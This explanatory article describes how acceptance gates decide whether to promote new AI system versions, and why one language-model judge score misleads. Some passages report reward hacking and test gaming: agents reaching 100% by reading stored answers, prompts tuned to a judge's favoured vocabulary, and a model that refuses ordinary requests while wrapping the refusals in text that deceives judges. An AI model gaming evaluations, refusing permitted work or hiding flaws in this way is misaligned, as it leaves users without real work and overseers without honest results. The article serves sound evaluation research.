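# Acceptance gates for AI candidates: how several checks are combined, and why one judge score should not decide promotion

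## What an acceptance gate decides

An acceptance gate is a fixed rule for deciding whether a new version of an AI system (the *candidate*) should replace the version in use (the *incumbent*). Based on test results, the gate promotes the candidate, rejects it, or holds it until more evidence comes in. Software teams have long run similar checks before a release. These checks are harder to do well for AI systems, because a small change in wording or training can alter behaviour in situations that no test covers, and because some systems now repeatedly propose changes to themselves. Much of the research on gates for such systems consists of preprints from 2026, and many of the results come from benchmarks or simulations.

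### The promotion loop

The loop around a gate has four steps: propose, evaluate, decide and deploy. A proposer produces the candidate. It may be an engineer, a search program or a language model that reads the incumbent's failures and rewrites its instructions. Evaluation then runs the candidate and the incumbent on test cases. Where no program can check an answer, the score often comes from a *judge*, a language model that scores or compares outputs. Adjudicated human review or an exact verifier is slower but more trusted, so it is used as a *reference evaluation* to check the judge. The gate uses the evidence to decide which version to deploy, and that version's successes and failures in use inform the next proposal.

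*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) represents the gate's decision in each round as a single variable, either 1 or 0. If it is 1, the candidate becomes the incumbent for the next round, and if it is 0, the old incumbent stays.

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a full training and acceptance loop at a food-delivery company that sought to replace the proprietary model in its customer-service agent with a smaller one of its own. The current version of the company's model serves part of the live traffic while a round-the-clock inspection looks for conversations that went wrong. The team traces each confirmed failure to the model or to another component, and trains the model on repairs of its own mistakes. The resulting candidate then takes a simulation test built from the latest operating procedures, and inspectors examine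 the conversations it produces. To advance, it needs a combined score at least equal to that of its deployed predecessor. It then goes through an online comparison with the proprietary model and needs a person's approval. Over five rounds, the share of inspected conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. The company reported these figures itself, using an inspection driven by an external language model.

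### What can be a candidate

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a scaffold, which is the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. A candidate can change either part. The smallest candidate is a new prompt, and a larger one changes an agent's instructions and tools together. A candidate can also be a checkpoint, a saved state of the model's weights during training. Scaffold changes are usually faster to make and easier to undo than changes to the model.

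A candidate can also be a full release. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) evaluates whole versions of systems that answer questions from a client's documents. A wrong answer does the client the same harm whether the model misread a document or the search step failed to find it.

What an acceptance decision can show depends partly on whether it covers the whole candidate or one part of it. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, use two gates in every round for a customer-service agent, one for the written rules it consults and another for its retrained weights. They tested the two layers separately. On airline tasks that the original agent had never solved, the success rate was 27% with the new rules and 5% with the new weights. On airline and retail tasks it had always solved, the rate was 87% to 93% with the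 new rules and 95% to 99% with the new weights. A single decision on both layers could accept poor weights because the new rules were good, or reject the good rules along with the weights.

Developers have to freeze the unit before the test, whatever kind it is, because an agent that keeps rewriting its memory after passing is no longer the agent that was tested.

### False promotion and false rejection

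A gate makes a *false promotion* when it accepts a candidate that does not meet the requirements, and a *false rejection* when it rejects one that does. Both terms depend on the requirements, and published definitions differ in an important way.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines V(A) as the average score that system A would earn over the whole population of tasks it might face. The true gain of candidate B over incumbent A is Δ = V(B) − V(A). The paper calls a promotion false if Δ ≤ γ, where the threshold γ is zero or more, so promoting a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent is false even when γ is zero. Gao and colleagues tolerate a loss of up to ε and count a promotion as unacceptable only if Δ ≤ −ε, so when ε is above zero, promoting an equally good candidate is acceptable. A team that wants proof of progress will prefer the first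 definition, which is stricter, but a team that changes its system for other reasons, such as cost, may only need to know that nothing important got worse.

A test only estimates Δ from a finite sample, and the estimate can be positive when the true gain is negative. *Greedy acceptance*, the common rule that keeps any candidate whose measured score is higher than the incumbent's, can therefore accept a candidate that is worse. Across three benchmarks and two models, Gao and colleagues found that on average 45.59% of the updates accepted by a greedy gate were worse than the version they replaced. Their statistical gate reduced this to 2.78%. Sun and colleagues had a language model propose up to eight changes per round to a data-classification program, for 200 rounds. Promoting the change with the best measured gain produced 75 false promotions over 30 runs, nearly a fifth of all promotions.

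The share of a gate's promotions that are false depends heavily on the quality of the proposals. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let models rewrite their own instructions and scored every candidate on 600 items that were not used to produce or choose candidates. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the setting. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates are real improvements, and a gate passes 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It promotes 18 good candidates and 8 bad ones, so almost a third of its promotions are false, even though it misjudges only 10% of all candidates.

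False rejections are harder to notice because a rejected candidate never goes into service, but simulations can estimate how often they happen. Before a set of rule edits reaches Zhang and colleagues' main gate, it must achieve at least four more successes than the current rules in a retest. In their simulations, this retest wrongly rejected 19% of edits that halved the failure rate on half of the failed tasks. It accepted 31% of edits that had no effect, but only 0.1% of edits that halved the success rate on half of the tasks the agent had always solved.

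*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that, when agents are treated as arbitrary programs, no procedure that always finishes can guarantee both that it never accepts a non-improvement and that it never misses an available improvement. No automatic reviewer, however good, can therefore avoid both errors in every case. The proof relies on self-referential constructions, so it gives little indication of how often a gate for a support agent will err.

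Requirements can also cover more than task scores. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a self-improving research agent, a candidate scored 0.944 on development tasks against the incumbent's 0.927, and both scored 1.000 on held-out tasks. The gate rejected the candidate because it cost 2.02 times as much to run, above a fixed limit of 1.5. The rejection was correct under the stated requirements, although it would look like a mistake to someone who saw only the scores.

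Holding a candidate is a separate outcome because a lack of evidence is different from evidence that the candidate is bad. *PEAR* (2026), on industrial search systems, labels a candidate "retain" when its results are inconclusive and keeps it at the same stage for further evaluation. Zeloni and colleagues use four outcomes: promote, manual review, block and not evaluable. If a judge returns malformed output, their system records an error and sends the case to a person, because recording a zero would make a failed measurement look like a very bad answer.

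### Why promotion differs from scoring

A wrong promotion changes the system and the starting point for the next round, whereas a wrong score in a report misleads readers until someone corrects it. *Operon-S1* (2026) trains a controller for biomedical agents. The promoted version takes control of the agent and also becomes the parent of the next version, which is trained on hard examples drawn from the parent's errors.

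Most loops reuse one set of test cases, so an incumbent that won partly by chance keeps its inflated score on that set, and later candidates have to beat it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. Their data fit it, though they did not isolate it as the cause. *Regimes* (2026), which studies a loop that improves an agent's long-term memory, points out that in a series of promotions, each version may pass as no worse than its predecessor, within the noise of the test, while the final version is no better than one from the middle of the series.

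The proposer also adapts to whatever decides which candidates are adopted. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, a work of theory and simulation, Lonkar (2026) argues that adoption differs from ordinary model selection partly because each proposal may depend on earlier verdicts. Lonkar adds that a candidate can change the mechanism that will later produce evidence about it, for instance by changing its output format. If the verdicts come from a judge, the search drifts towards candidates the judge mistakenly favours, as Wahi (2026) reports in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* from months of running such loops in production.

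One defence is to tell the proposer as little as possible. The loop in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) compares candidate and incumbent on hidden cases and returns only "accept" or "reject". These replies still reveal some information, which Sun and colleagues measure by counting the possible promotion histories. With K candidates per round, p promotions in the previous t − 1 rounds could have happened in C(t − 1, p) × K^p ways, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which rounds ended in a promotion. Eight candidates per round and three promotions in the previous ten rounds give 61,440 possible histories, and the proposer may respond differently to each. The gate requires stronger evidence as this number grows.

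It is less clear how much harm a false promotion does in the end. In Sun and colleagues' experiment with 2,000 evaluation cases, the greedy loop made 75 false promotions and finished 7.04 percentage points above its starting point, while their own gate made none and finished 7.02 points above. Hu and Tang likewise found that the stricter rules they tested did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. Later gains can evidently make up for earlier mistakes when only average accuracy is at stake, but not for a refund that an agent has already paid to the wrong person. Lonkar notes that restoring the old configuration does not reverse actions outside the system.

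### An invented example

In this invented example, a company has written a new prompt for its customer-support agent. The candidate is the agent with the new prompt, and the incumbent is the agent with the old one. Both use the same model and tools. A judge rates their answers out of 10, and the mean score is 7.9 for the incumbent and 8.4 for the candidate.

Under greedy acceptance, the company would promote the candidate on that number alone. But it also has other evidence. It ran both versions on 1,000 held-out tasks whose outcomes a program can check, and recorded how confident each version said it was. It put the candidate through 300 trap runs, which are conversations written to tempt the agent into an action its rules forbid. Human reviewers re-examined 200 of the candidate's answers that the judge had passed. Three judges also gave verdicts on the same answers, and the company counted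 the answers on which they disagreed.

| Evidence | Incumbent | Candidate | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean judge score | 7.9 | 8.4 | Does the judge prefer the new answers? |
| Held-out tasks solved, of 1,000 | 780 | 806 | Is the candidate better at the work, or could chance explain the lead? |
| Tasks solved by this version only | 70 | 96 | What does the change break, and what does it repair? |
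| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.91 | Does the agent's confidence match how often it is right? |
| Forbidden actions in 300 trap runs | not tested | 0 | How common could forbidden actions still be? |
| Judge passes overturned by reviewers, of 200 | not audited | 9 | How often does the judge pass an answer that it should fail? |
| Cases on which three judges split | 6% | 14% | Why do the judges agree less about the new answers, and who should settle those cases? |

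Both versions solve the same 710 tasks and fail the same 124, so they differ on the other 166. The new prompt repairs 96 of these and breaks 70. The totals show only its lead of 26, which could also have come from 26 repairs and no losses. *SAGE* (2026) identifies hiding such differences as a fault of gates that use only an aggregate score. The overturned passes and split verdicts raise a separate doubt about the 8.4, because a judge gave that score and they bear on the judge as well as the agent.

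## How a single judge score misleads a promotion decision

The candidate in the invented example leads by 8.4 to 7.9 on the judge's scale. Random error could account for part of that lead, because a judge may score the same answer 8 the first time and 7 the second. Collecting four times as many independent scores would halve the standard error of the mean. But more scores don't reduce *systematic error*, which recurs whenever an answer has the feature that causes it. If the judge overrates answers that open with an apology, and the new prompt makes the agent apologise, the candidate's score will be too high by the same amount however many times the company repeats the run.

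A judge's systematic error can mislead a promotion decision when it differs between candidate and incumbent, because it can then reverse their order. Some systematic errors do no harm. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a judge that adds the same constant to every score. The ranking is still right, so picking the highest score still picks the best answer.

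### Why selection drifts towards the judge's mistakes

Suppose a loop proposes ten prompts per round and keeps the one with the highest judge score, and in one round all ten are equally good. One of them makes the agent apologise, so the judge gives it a few extra tenths and it wins. The next ten proposals all start from that prompt. Some make the agent apologise more than others, and the judge's error again decides which one wins. After enough rounds, the apologies take up space that the answer needed, and the agent gets worse while its score continues to rise. This can happen even if the proposer has no information about the judge because, as Wahi points out, keeping the high scorers can be enough to make a rare error common.

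This is a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows why random noise is the lesser part of the problem. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, then the expected true lead over the average is the measured lead multiplied by Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). When the two variances are equal, half of a measured lead is real on average. A higher score still means higher expected quality, however strongly one selects for it. So if quality falls as the score rises, either the noise breaks these assumptions, for instance because a few errors are enormous, or the judge's errors depend on what it is scoring.

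Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such a fall with reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer and which developers use to train language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked both scores. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold-standard score rose and then fell.

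In one of their two methods, *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The gold-standard gain followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. Larger reward models and more training data improved the gold-standard scores. The team attributed most of the decline to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which is true for the lengths in its training data but not beyond them.

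The amount of selection a reward model can support depends on its training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K passes roughly log M, more optimisation brings no further achievable gain and risks a decline. To double the useful amount of optimisation, a developer must roughly square the number of comparisons. The judge in an acceptance gate is often a general-purpose model with no known M, so a team cannot use the formula to calculate how many rounds of selection are safe. The finding does suggest that a fixed judge supports only a limited amount of selection.

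Wahi's framework paper cites an analysis of selection among outputs in which true quality may rise and then fall, but may also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A team therefore cannot assume that the first few rounds of optimizing against a flawed judge are harmless.

A search also exploits some of a judge's blind spots more than others. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiply how often a model produces a kind of flawed answer by how often the judge accepts it. A flaw that appears in 4% of answers and passes half the time produces twice as many wrongful passes as one that appears in 1% and always passes. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with a judge's verdict as the only reward. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the flaw with the highest product took hold first, while the flaw the judge accepted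 most often came first in only six.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges, the one with an accuracy of 0.979 was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the one with 0.933 was exploited in only one. All the exploitation happened on hard problems, where a wrongly accepted answer is often the only success in its group and so strongly affects training. A promotion loop that works on the incumbent's failures may face similar conditions. But Lyu and colleagues had seeded the flaws into the model because it almost never produced them by itself. Prompt search may also behave differently from training.

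### Failures in production loops

Wahi's field report on production loops covers ten test suites of 9 to 100 cases each, nine on legal and commercial documents and one on code quality. In some loops, a language model rewrites the instructions of an agent that does the work, and in others it rewrites those of a judge to bring the judge's ratings closer to human experts' ratings. The report describes PROCTOR, the architecture Wahi now uses to contain the failures.

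Wahi counts eleven failure modes in four classes, although the catalogue itself has twelve entries.

| Class | Failures in the catalogue |
|---|---|
| Judge bias | Leniency towards tidy work with serious faults; trivial faults ranked above grave ones; correct reasoning failed for its wording; scores that come before the reasons for them |
| Scoring software and metrics | A default score that hides a broken output; a crash on an unexpected format; an overlap threshold that fails correct extracts |
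| Reference labels | Inverted labels; a test case with an impossible expected answer |
| Reward hacking | Access to stored answers; imitation of the judge's preferred vocabulary; a judge prompt that fits only its tuning set |

The judge was consistently too lenient, which is dangerous when its scores are used to select candidates. One code library contained working passwords and silently discarded every error, yet the judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised its error handling as defensive. A service that leaked memory until it crashed got a 4 for robustness from the judge and a 1 from a human expert.

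An early prototype of the judge-improving loop promoted a prompt with no rubric. At the start, the judge's ratings differed from the human ratings by 0.96 points on average. The optimiser then replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge returned prose without any ratings, and the software that reads the ratings silently entered a 3 for every quality. These 3s happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's earlier mix of 4s and 5s, so the average error fell to 0.92 and the gate promoted the new prompt. Only a human audit caught the mistake. Recording malformed output as an error, as Zeloni and colleagues do, would have exposed the problem immediately.

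Another loop made an agent worse because the labels were wrong. The software that turned reviewers' feedback into labels marked a clause as compliant whenever it didn't find a particular text string. As a result, an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses was labelled as compliant. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm. The optimiser treated the report as an error to fix and deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. A better judge would have led to the same result, because this one had worked as intended.

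In a compliance suite, a judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave too much weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with these terms. The judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. Anyone who saw only the judge's score would have thought this was the best update of the project.

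Agents scored 100% on a 47-case contract suite when they could access stored copies of the expected answers. With the copies removed and their tools disabled, they scored 68.1%. On five other suites, agents also scored 100% with the answers accessible, but between 35.3% and 88.9% without the copies or tools. A judge that compares answers with the expected ones could not have detected the problem, because the answers matched.

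### Attempts to build a better judge

Wahi tried to repair the judge in six rounds on the code-quality suite. The table shows how many of the 54 code directories received a rating that exactly matched the reference label, and the average size of the judge's errors.

| Round | Change to the judge's instructions | Exact matches | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
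| 2 | Tighter definitions, to counter leniency | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in backend code | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for subscription leaks in frontend code | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of better wording did not improve the judge's results, but changing the order of its output did. Wahi concludes that a judge may not follow advice in a rubric but has to follow a constraint on what it writes first. The evidence for this is thin. The reported gain of 9.3 percentage points is over round 5. The gain over the original rubric is only three directories, and rerunning an unchanged suite typically moves the result by up to one directory. The labels are also weak evidence, because senior engineers rated only 15 of the directories and a model tuned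 to their ratings labelled the other 39. The table therefore mostly measures agreement between two models. The final prompt matched 80% of the labels in a 15-directory tuning set but only 51.9% over all 54. Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting, though the change from human to model-made labels may explain some of it.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that score immediately. They trained both kinds to imitate the scores of a larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, which served as the gold standard. They then trained language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these smaller judges. With judges that did not reason, the 2022 pattern recurred. Most models reached the training judge's maximum score of 9, while their gold-standard scores collapsed. Larger judges of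 this type delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Models trained against reasoning judges also scored well with the gold standard, so they appeared to have improved.

A model built on Llama 3.1 8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests and to surround the refusal with text that misled the judge into accepting it as correct. The team found this pattern across the 100 outputs it inspected by hand. The pattern also misled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training and is the judge for the creative-writing section of the benchmark Arena-Hard. The model scored 89.6% on that section, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The team rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions to target the pattern, but the judge still missed it.

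Models that the team trained from two other starting points did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard. Both of the judges that were fooled date from 2025, so newer ones may be harder to fool. But approval from a second judge is weak protection if both judges miss the same flaws. Early tests would have given little warning, because gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rose sharply. A sudden jump in a judge's score is a good reason to read the outputs.

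A judge's agreement with the gold standard on a fixed set of answers did not predict the results of training against that judge. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 for agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect, and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Training against the first judge produced a model with low gold-standard scores, and training against the second produced one that got high scores by deception, so neither model should be promoted.

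High overall agreement can mislead even when nothing has been optimised against the judge. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used GPT-5 to score, from 0 to 100, four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Across all answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But when GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers to a prompt, it achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

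The gap arises because the overall figure combines two abilities, recognizing which prompts get better or worse answers and telling apart answers to the same prompt. Some prompts get poor answers from every system, and a judge that scores all of those answers low agrees with the reference without telling them apart. Landesberg splits each score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of that in the reference scores. The correlation between the judge's deviations and the reference deviations was only 0.27. Ties made matters worse because the judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both answers the same score in about two thirds of the comparisons.

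Direct comparison can fix some of this. When the judge compared two answers directly instead of scoring each separately, it recovered 61.2% of the possible gain on 7,000 pairs, up from 21.1%. With four answers and a strict budget, however, direct comparison did worse than separate scores. The choice of judge also made a large difference. Among five judges on a smaller sample, GPT-5.2 recovered 69.4% and Llama 3.3 70B only 18.6%. The test set can make any judge look better than it is. Adding deliberately bad answers to the main benchmark raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 without making the judge any better at separating good answers.

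Landesberg allows that overall agreement can be the right measure for ranking whole systems. An acceptance gate also compares whole systems, but it usually runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same prompts. Subtracting the incumbent's score from the candidate's then removes the effect of prompt difficulty, so the comparison depends on how well the judge can tell apart two answers to the same prompt. Averaging over many prompts reduces the judge's random errors but does not remove a consistent preference for one version's style. A team validating a judge for a gate should therefore measure agreement on these score differences, using pairs of answers as similar as the candidate's and the incumbent's.

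### Checks that outrank the judge

PROCTOR uses a judge but does not let it make the final decision. The Critic diagnoses the failures, the Optimizer drafts a change to the prompt, and the Teacher, a language-model judge, grades the draft. Only the Orchestrator can run tests or apply a change. Before the Teacher sees a draft, the Orchestrator runs four mechanical checks on it. They limit the number of new examples and the number of edits, look for instructions that would send the agent to files or outside tools, and confirm that the prompt still parses and specifies the same output format.

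The Orchestrator applies a draft only if it passes all four mechanical checks and the Teacher approves it, so the Teacher cannot overrule a mechanical rejection. The Orchestrator then reruns the training cases and keeps the change only if the pass rate is at least as high as before. Running the mechanical checks first and the full rerun last also saves money, because the checks cost next to nothing, a grading takes on the order of ten thousand tokens, and a full rerun takes tens of millions.

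Over roughly fifty iterations, Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversals. Six followed a drop in the pass rate, three involved instructions to use tools, two involved too many examples, one involved the placeholder rubric, and one came from a test case that no honest agent can pass. The six drops are the best evidence for limiting the Teacher's authority, because the Teacher had approved all six changes, including one that cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

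The rest of the log is less convincing. It lists the placeholder rubric as a rejection by the gates, although by Wahi's account the gate promoted that prompt and a person caught it. The two rejections for too many examples seem to come from mismatched rule files. The Optimizer's instructions allowed three new examples but the check allowed only one, so those drafts may have been good. The log also has no count of bad changes that got through, so it cannot show how reliable the gates are.

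Mechanical checks can still be wrong. The default score of 3, the crash on an unexpected format and the overlap threshold were all faults in deterministic code. The vocabulary trick raised the pass rate and would also have satisfied the four checks as described. A held-out set scored by the same judge would not have helped, because the judge would have overrated the same vocabulary there. A separate measure, the agent's precision in finding defects, exposed the trick. An acceptance gate therefore needs evidence that does not depend on the judge, and a fixed rule is useful because it prevents a high judge score from overriding that evidence.

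Wahi calls a test case that no honest agent can pass a "canary". The first was an accident. A faulty case in the 47-case contract suite required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, and the agents with access to stored answers were exposed when they passed it. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose, so that a score of 100% triggers an investigation before any promotion. A canary can reveal a leak that nobody has thought of, and it adds just one case to each suite. It does not detect a judge's bias, and an agent that cheated selectively could fail the canary and escape notice.

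The field report has one author and covers systems that outsiders cannot inspect. It uses models from a single family and one run per result, and most suites have fewer than 20 cases. Wahi defends only one generalisation result, from the 100-case suite, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on 19 held-out cases. The report provides good evidence that these failures occur, but almost none on how often they occur or how much PROCTOR reduces them.

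### What a judge score can still do

Wahi would keep judges, and regards them as the only scalable way to evaluate meaning. One of his own alternatives, a compliance metric, counted an extract as correct if its words overlapped enough with the expected passage, so it failed correct extracts that left out boilerplate. Human reviewers do better on such cases, but a loop that tests ten candidates on 500 open-ended answers each would need 5,000 readings per round. Wahi had a model label most of the code-quality suite because otherwise there would have been no benchmark. A gate without a judge will usually have no measure of tone, clarity or the soundness of an explanation.

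A judge's score is best suited to decisions where mistakes do little harm. A loop can use it to choose which drafts deserve an expensive test run, since a mistake there wastes a run or loses a draft but doesn't deploy anything. Low scores are also useful after a search has optimized for the score. A high score may then reflect the judge's mistakes, whereas a low one means that the candidate scored poorly despite every chance to exploit them. But judges also fail good work. One of Wahi's judges marked an agent wrong for reporting an illegal three-year contract term instead of a stray semicolon. A low score should therefore hold a candidate for review, and a person can decide whether to reject it.

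If open-ended quality is a requirement, a minimum judge score can be one of the conditions for promotion, provided that a reference evaluation has checked the judge on the candidate's own outputs. It isn't enough for the judge to have agreed with the reference evaluation on older outputs, because selection may since have moved the candidate towards answers that the judge scores wrongly. In the invented example, the half-point lead was a good reason to run the 1,000 held-out tasks and the 300 trap runs. If the results of either had been unfavourable to the candidate, a higher judge score would not have justified promoting it.

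## How the checks are combined into one decision

Under a *conjunctive rule*, a candidate must pass every required check to be promoted, so a high judge score cannot make up for a failed task test. A *compensatory rule*, such as a weighted average, lets a high score on one measure offset a low score on another. A company can therefore promote different candidates from the same evidence, depending on which kind of rule it uses.

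### Averages and minimum scores

Suppose a company has two candidates to replace its support agent and scores every version from 0 to 1 on four measures. The figures are invented.

| Measure | Weight | Minimum | Incumbent | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Refund rules followed | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Clarity | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
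| Speed | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.811 | 0.870 | 0.825 |

Candidate A has the highest weighted average, even though it breaks the refund rules in 14% of refund cases, compared with 3% for the incumbent. The extra violations lower A's average by 0.033, but its gain in clarity alone raises it by 0.032. A conjunctive rule, which requires a candidate to meet the minimum on every check, rejects A for missing one minimum and promotes B.

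Giving the refund rules more weight would not solve the problem. A's average would fall below the incumbent's only if that weight exceeded 0.54, with the other weights reduced in proportion. Even then, a later candidate with larger gains elsewhere could break the rules just as often and still average higher than the incumbent.

Komarla and Szymanski (2026), in *MERCI Cards*, combine quality scores one way to choose a model and another way to decide whether to release the system built on it. They describe a system at a legal nonprofit that turns sentencing statistics into draft reports for claims under the California Racial Justice Act. To choose the underlying model, they compared 11 configurations on a weighted sum of nine quality scores, minus penalties for cost and delay. To release the system, they require a minimum on each quality score as well as on the average. In the second round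 of development, the judge gave the system an average of 0.92, but only 0.74 for comparing the statistical methods and 0.75 for stating the limits of the data. The system would have failed a minimum of 0.80 on both. The team had not set any minimums in advance, and it decided to revise the system before releasing it.

Under a conjunctive rule, where every score must meet its minimum, an error in one score can decide the outcome, but it has little effect on an average of nine scores. Three legal experts gave the same reports 0.96 for stating the limits of the data, so one of the two failures depends on whose scores count. The experts' scores were weak evidence too, because their agreement with one another was only 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

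Averaging is appropriate when a gain on one measure can make up for a loss on another. For example, a company may accept a two-second delay in return for cheaper answers, and the weights set how much delay a given saving is worth. Averaging also suits several noisy scores that measure the same quality, because their random errors partly cancel. It is wrong for requirements such as privacy, because clearer answers don't make up for disclosing a customer's data.

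Even where trading is acceptable, a measure's weight may not reflect how much it affects the decision. Komarla and Szymanski rescale each measure so that the lowest value among the candidates becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the candidates' costs range from 6 to 8 cents per answer, and cost and quality have the same weight, that two-cent difference counts as much as the difference between the lowest and highest quality scores. Adding one very expensive candidate would make the two cents almost irrelevant and could change the order of the others.

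Minimums also have a drawback. In the invented table, a candidate that solved 74% of tasks would fail no matter how well it did on everything else. A team should therefore set minimums only for results it will not compromise on, and can use an average to rank the candidates that meet them. Komarla and Szymanski allow a similar combination, where the team sets hard limits on cost and delay and then picks the candidate with the best weighted quality.

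Averaging can also hide a failure within a single measure. If an agent does something disastrous in one conversation out of 1,000, its average score falls by at most 0.001. Lonkar recommends setting a separate hard limit on such events and warns that one overall score can also hide worse results for a particular group of users.

### What an extra required check can do

Under a conjunctive rule, adding a judge to a gate cannot increase the number of candidates that get through without meeting the requirements, even if the judge is very bad. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves this for checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished a step of its work, and the proof applies equally to promotion. The result is useful because teams often hesitate to add a judge when they don't know how reliable it is.

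The false-promotion rate is the share of unfit candidates that the gate promotes, and the false-rejection rate is the share of fit candidates that it rejects. Suppose we add a new check J to an existing gate D and require candidates to pass both. D alone would have promoted any unfit candidate that passes both, so adding J cannot raise the false-promotion rate. Every fit candidate that D rejects still fails, and J may reject others, so adding J cannot lower the false-rejection rate.

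If passing either D or J is enough, every candidate that D promotes still gets through, fit or unfit, and J may let in more. The false-promotion rate therefore cannot be lower than with D alone, and the false-rejection rate cannot be higher.

For example, suppose the existing gate passes 10% of unfit candidates and 90% of fit ones, and the company adds a check that passes half of all candidates at random. If candidates must pass both, the gate promotes 5% of the unfit and 45% of the fit. If passing either is enough, it promotes 55% of the unfit and 95% of the fit.

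The proof doesn't depend on J's accuracy, so it holds even when someone is trying to deceive the judge. A candidate's output might contain text that causes the judge to approve it, but that text has no effect on a program that checks whether the agent issued the right refund. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software combines checks only with "and" and returns an error if a user asks for anything else.

The theorem does not rule out a rise in the share of promotions that are false. In the earlier example of 100 candidates, the gate promoted 18 fit ones and 8 unfit ones. If the company adds a judge that approves all 8 unfit candidates but only 9 of the 18 fit ones, there are still 8 false promotions, but their share rises from 31% to 47%. In a loop that keeps proposing similar candidates until one passes, this share is the chance that the promoted candidate is unfit. A judge that approves unfit candidates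 more often than fit ones can therefore do harm even under a conjunctive rule.

The chance of a wrong pass also grows with repeated attempts, as Bhardwaj and colleagues point out. If its errors are independent, a gate that passes 5% of unfit candidates has about a 40% chance of passing at least one out of ten. A check that rejects good candidates adds to this risk, because it prolongs the search and gives the gate more chances to pass an unfit one.

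### Why a conjunction needs no correction for the number of checks

Suppose a gate has seven checks, each a statistical test with at most a 5% chance of passing a candidate that fails that test's requirement. Under a conjunctive rule, which promotes a candidate only if it passes every check, the seven tests don't need stricter thresholds than a single test would, even though there are seven chances to make a mistake.

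An unfit candidate fails at least one requirement, such as following the refund rules. To be promoted, it must pass all seven checks, including the one on refund rules, which it passes at most 5% of the time. The gate therefore promotes it at most 5% of the time. The other six checks can only lower its chance of promotion, whether or not their errors are correlated.

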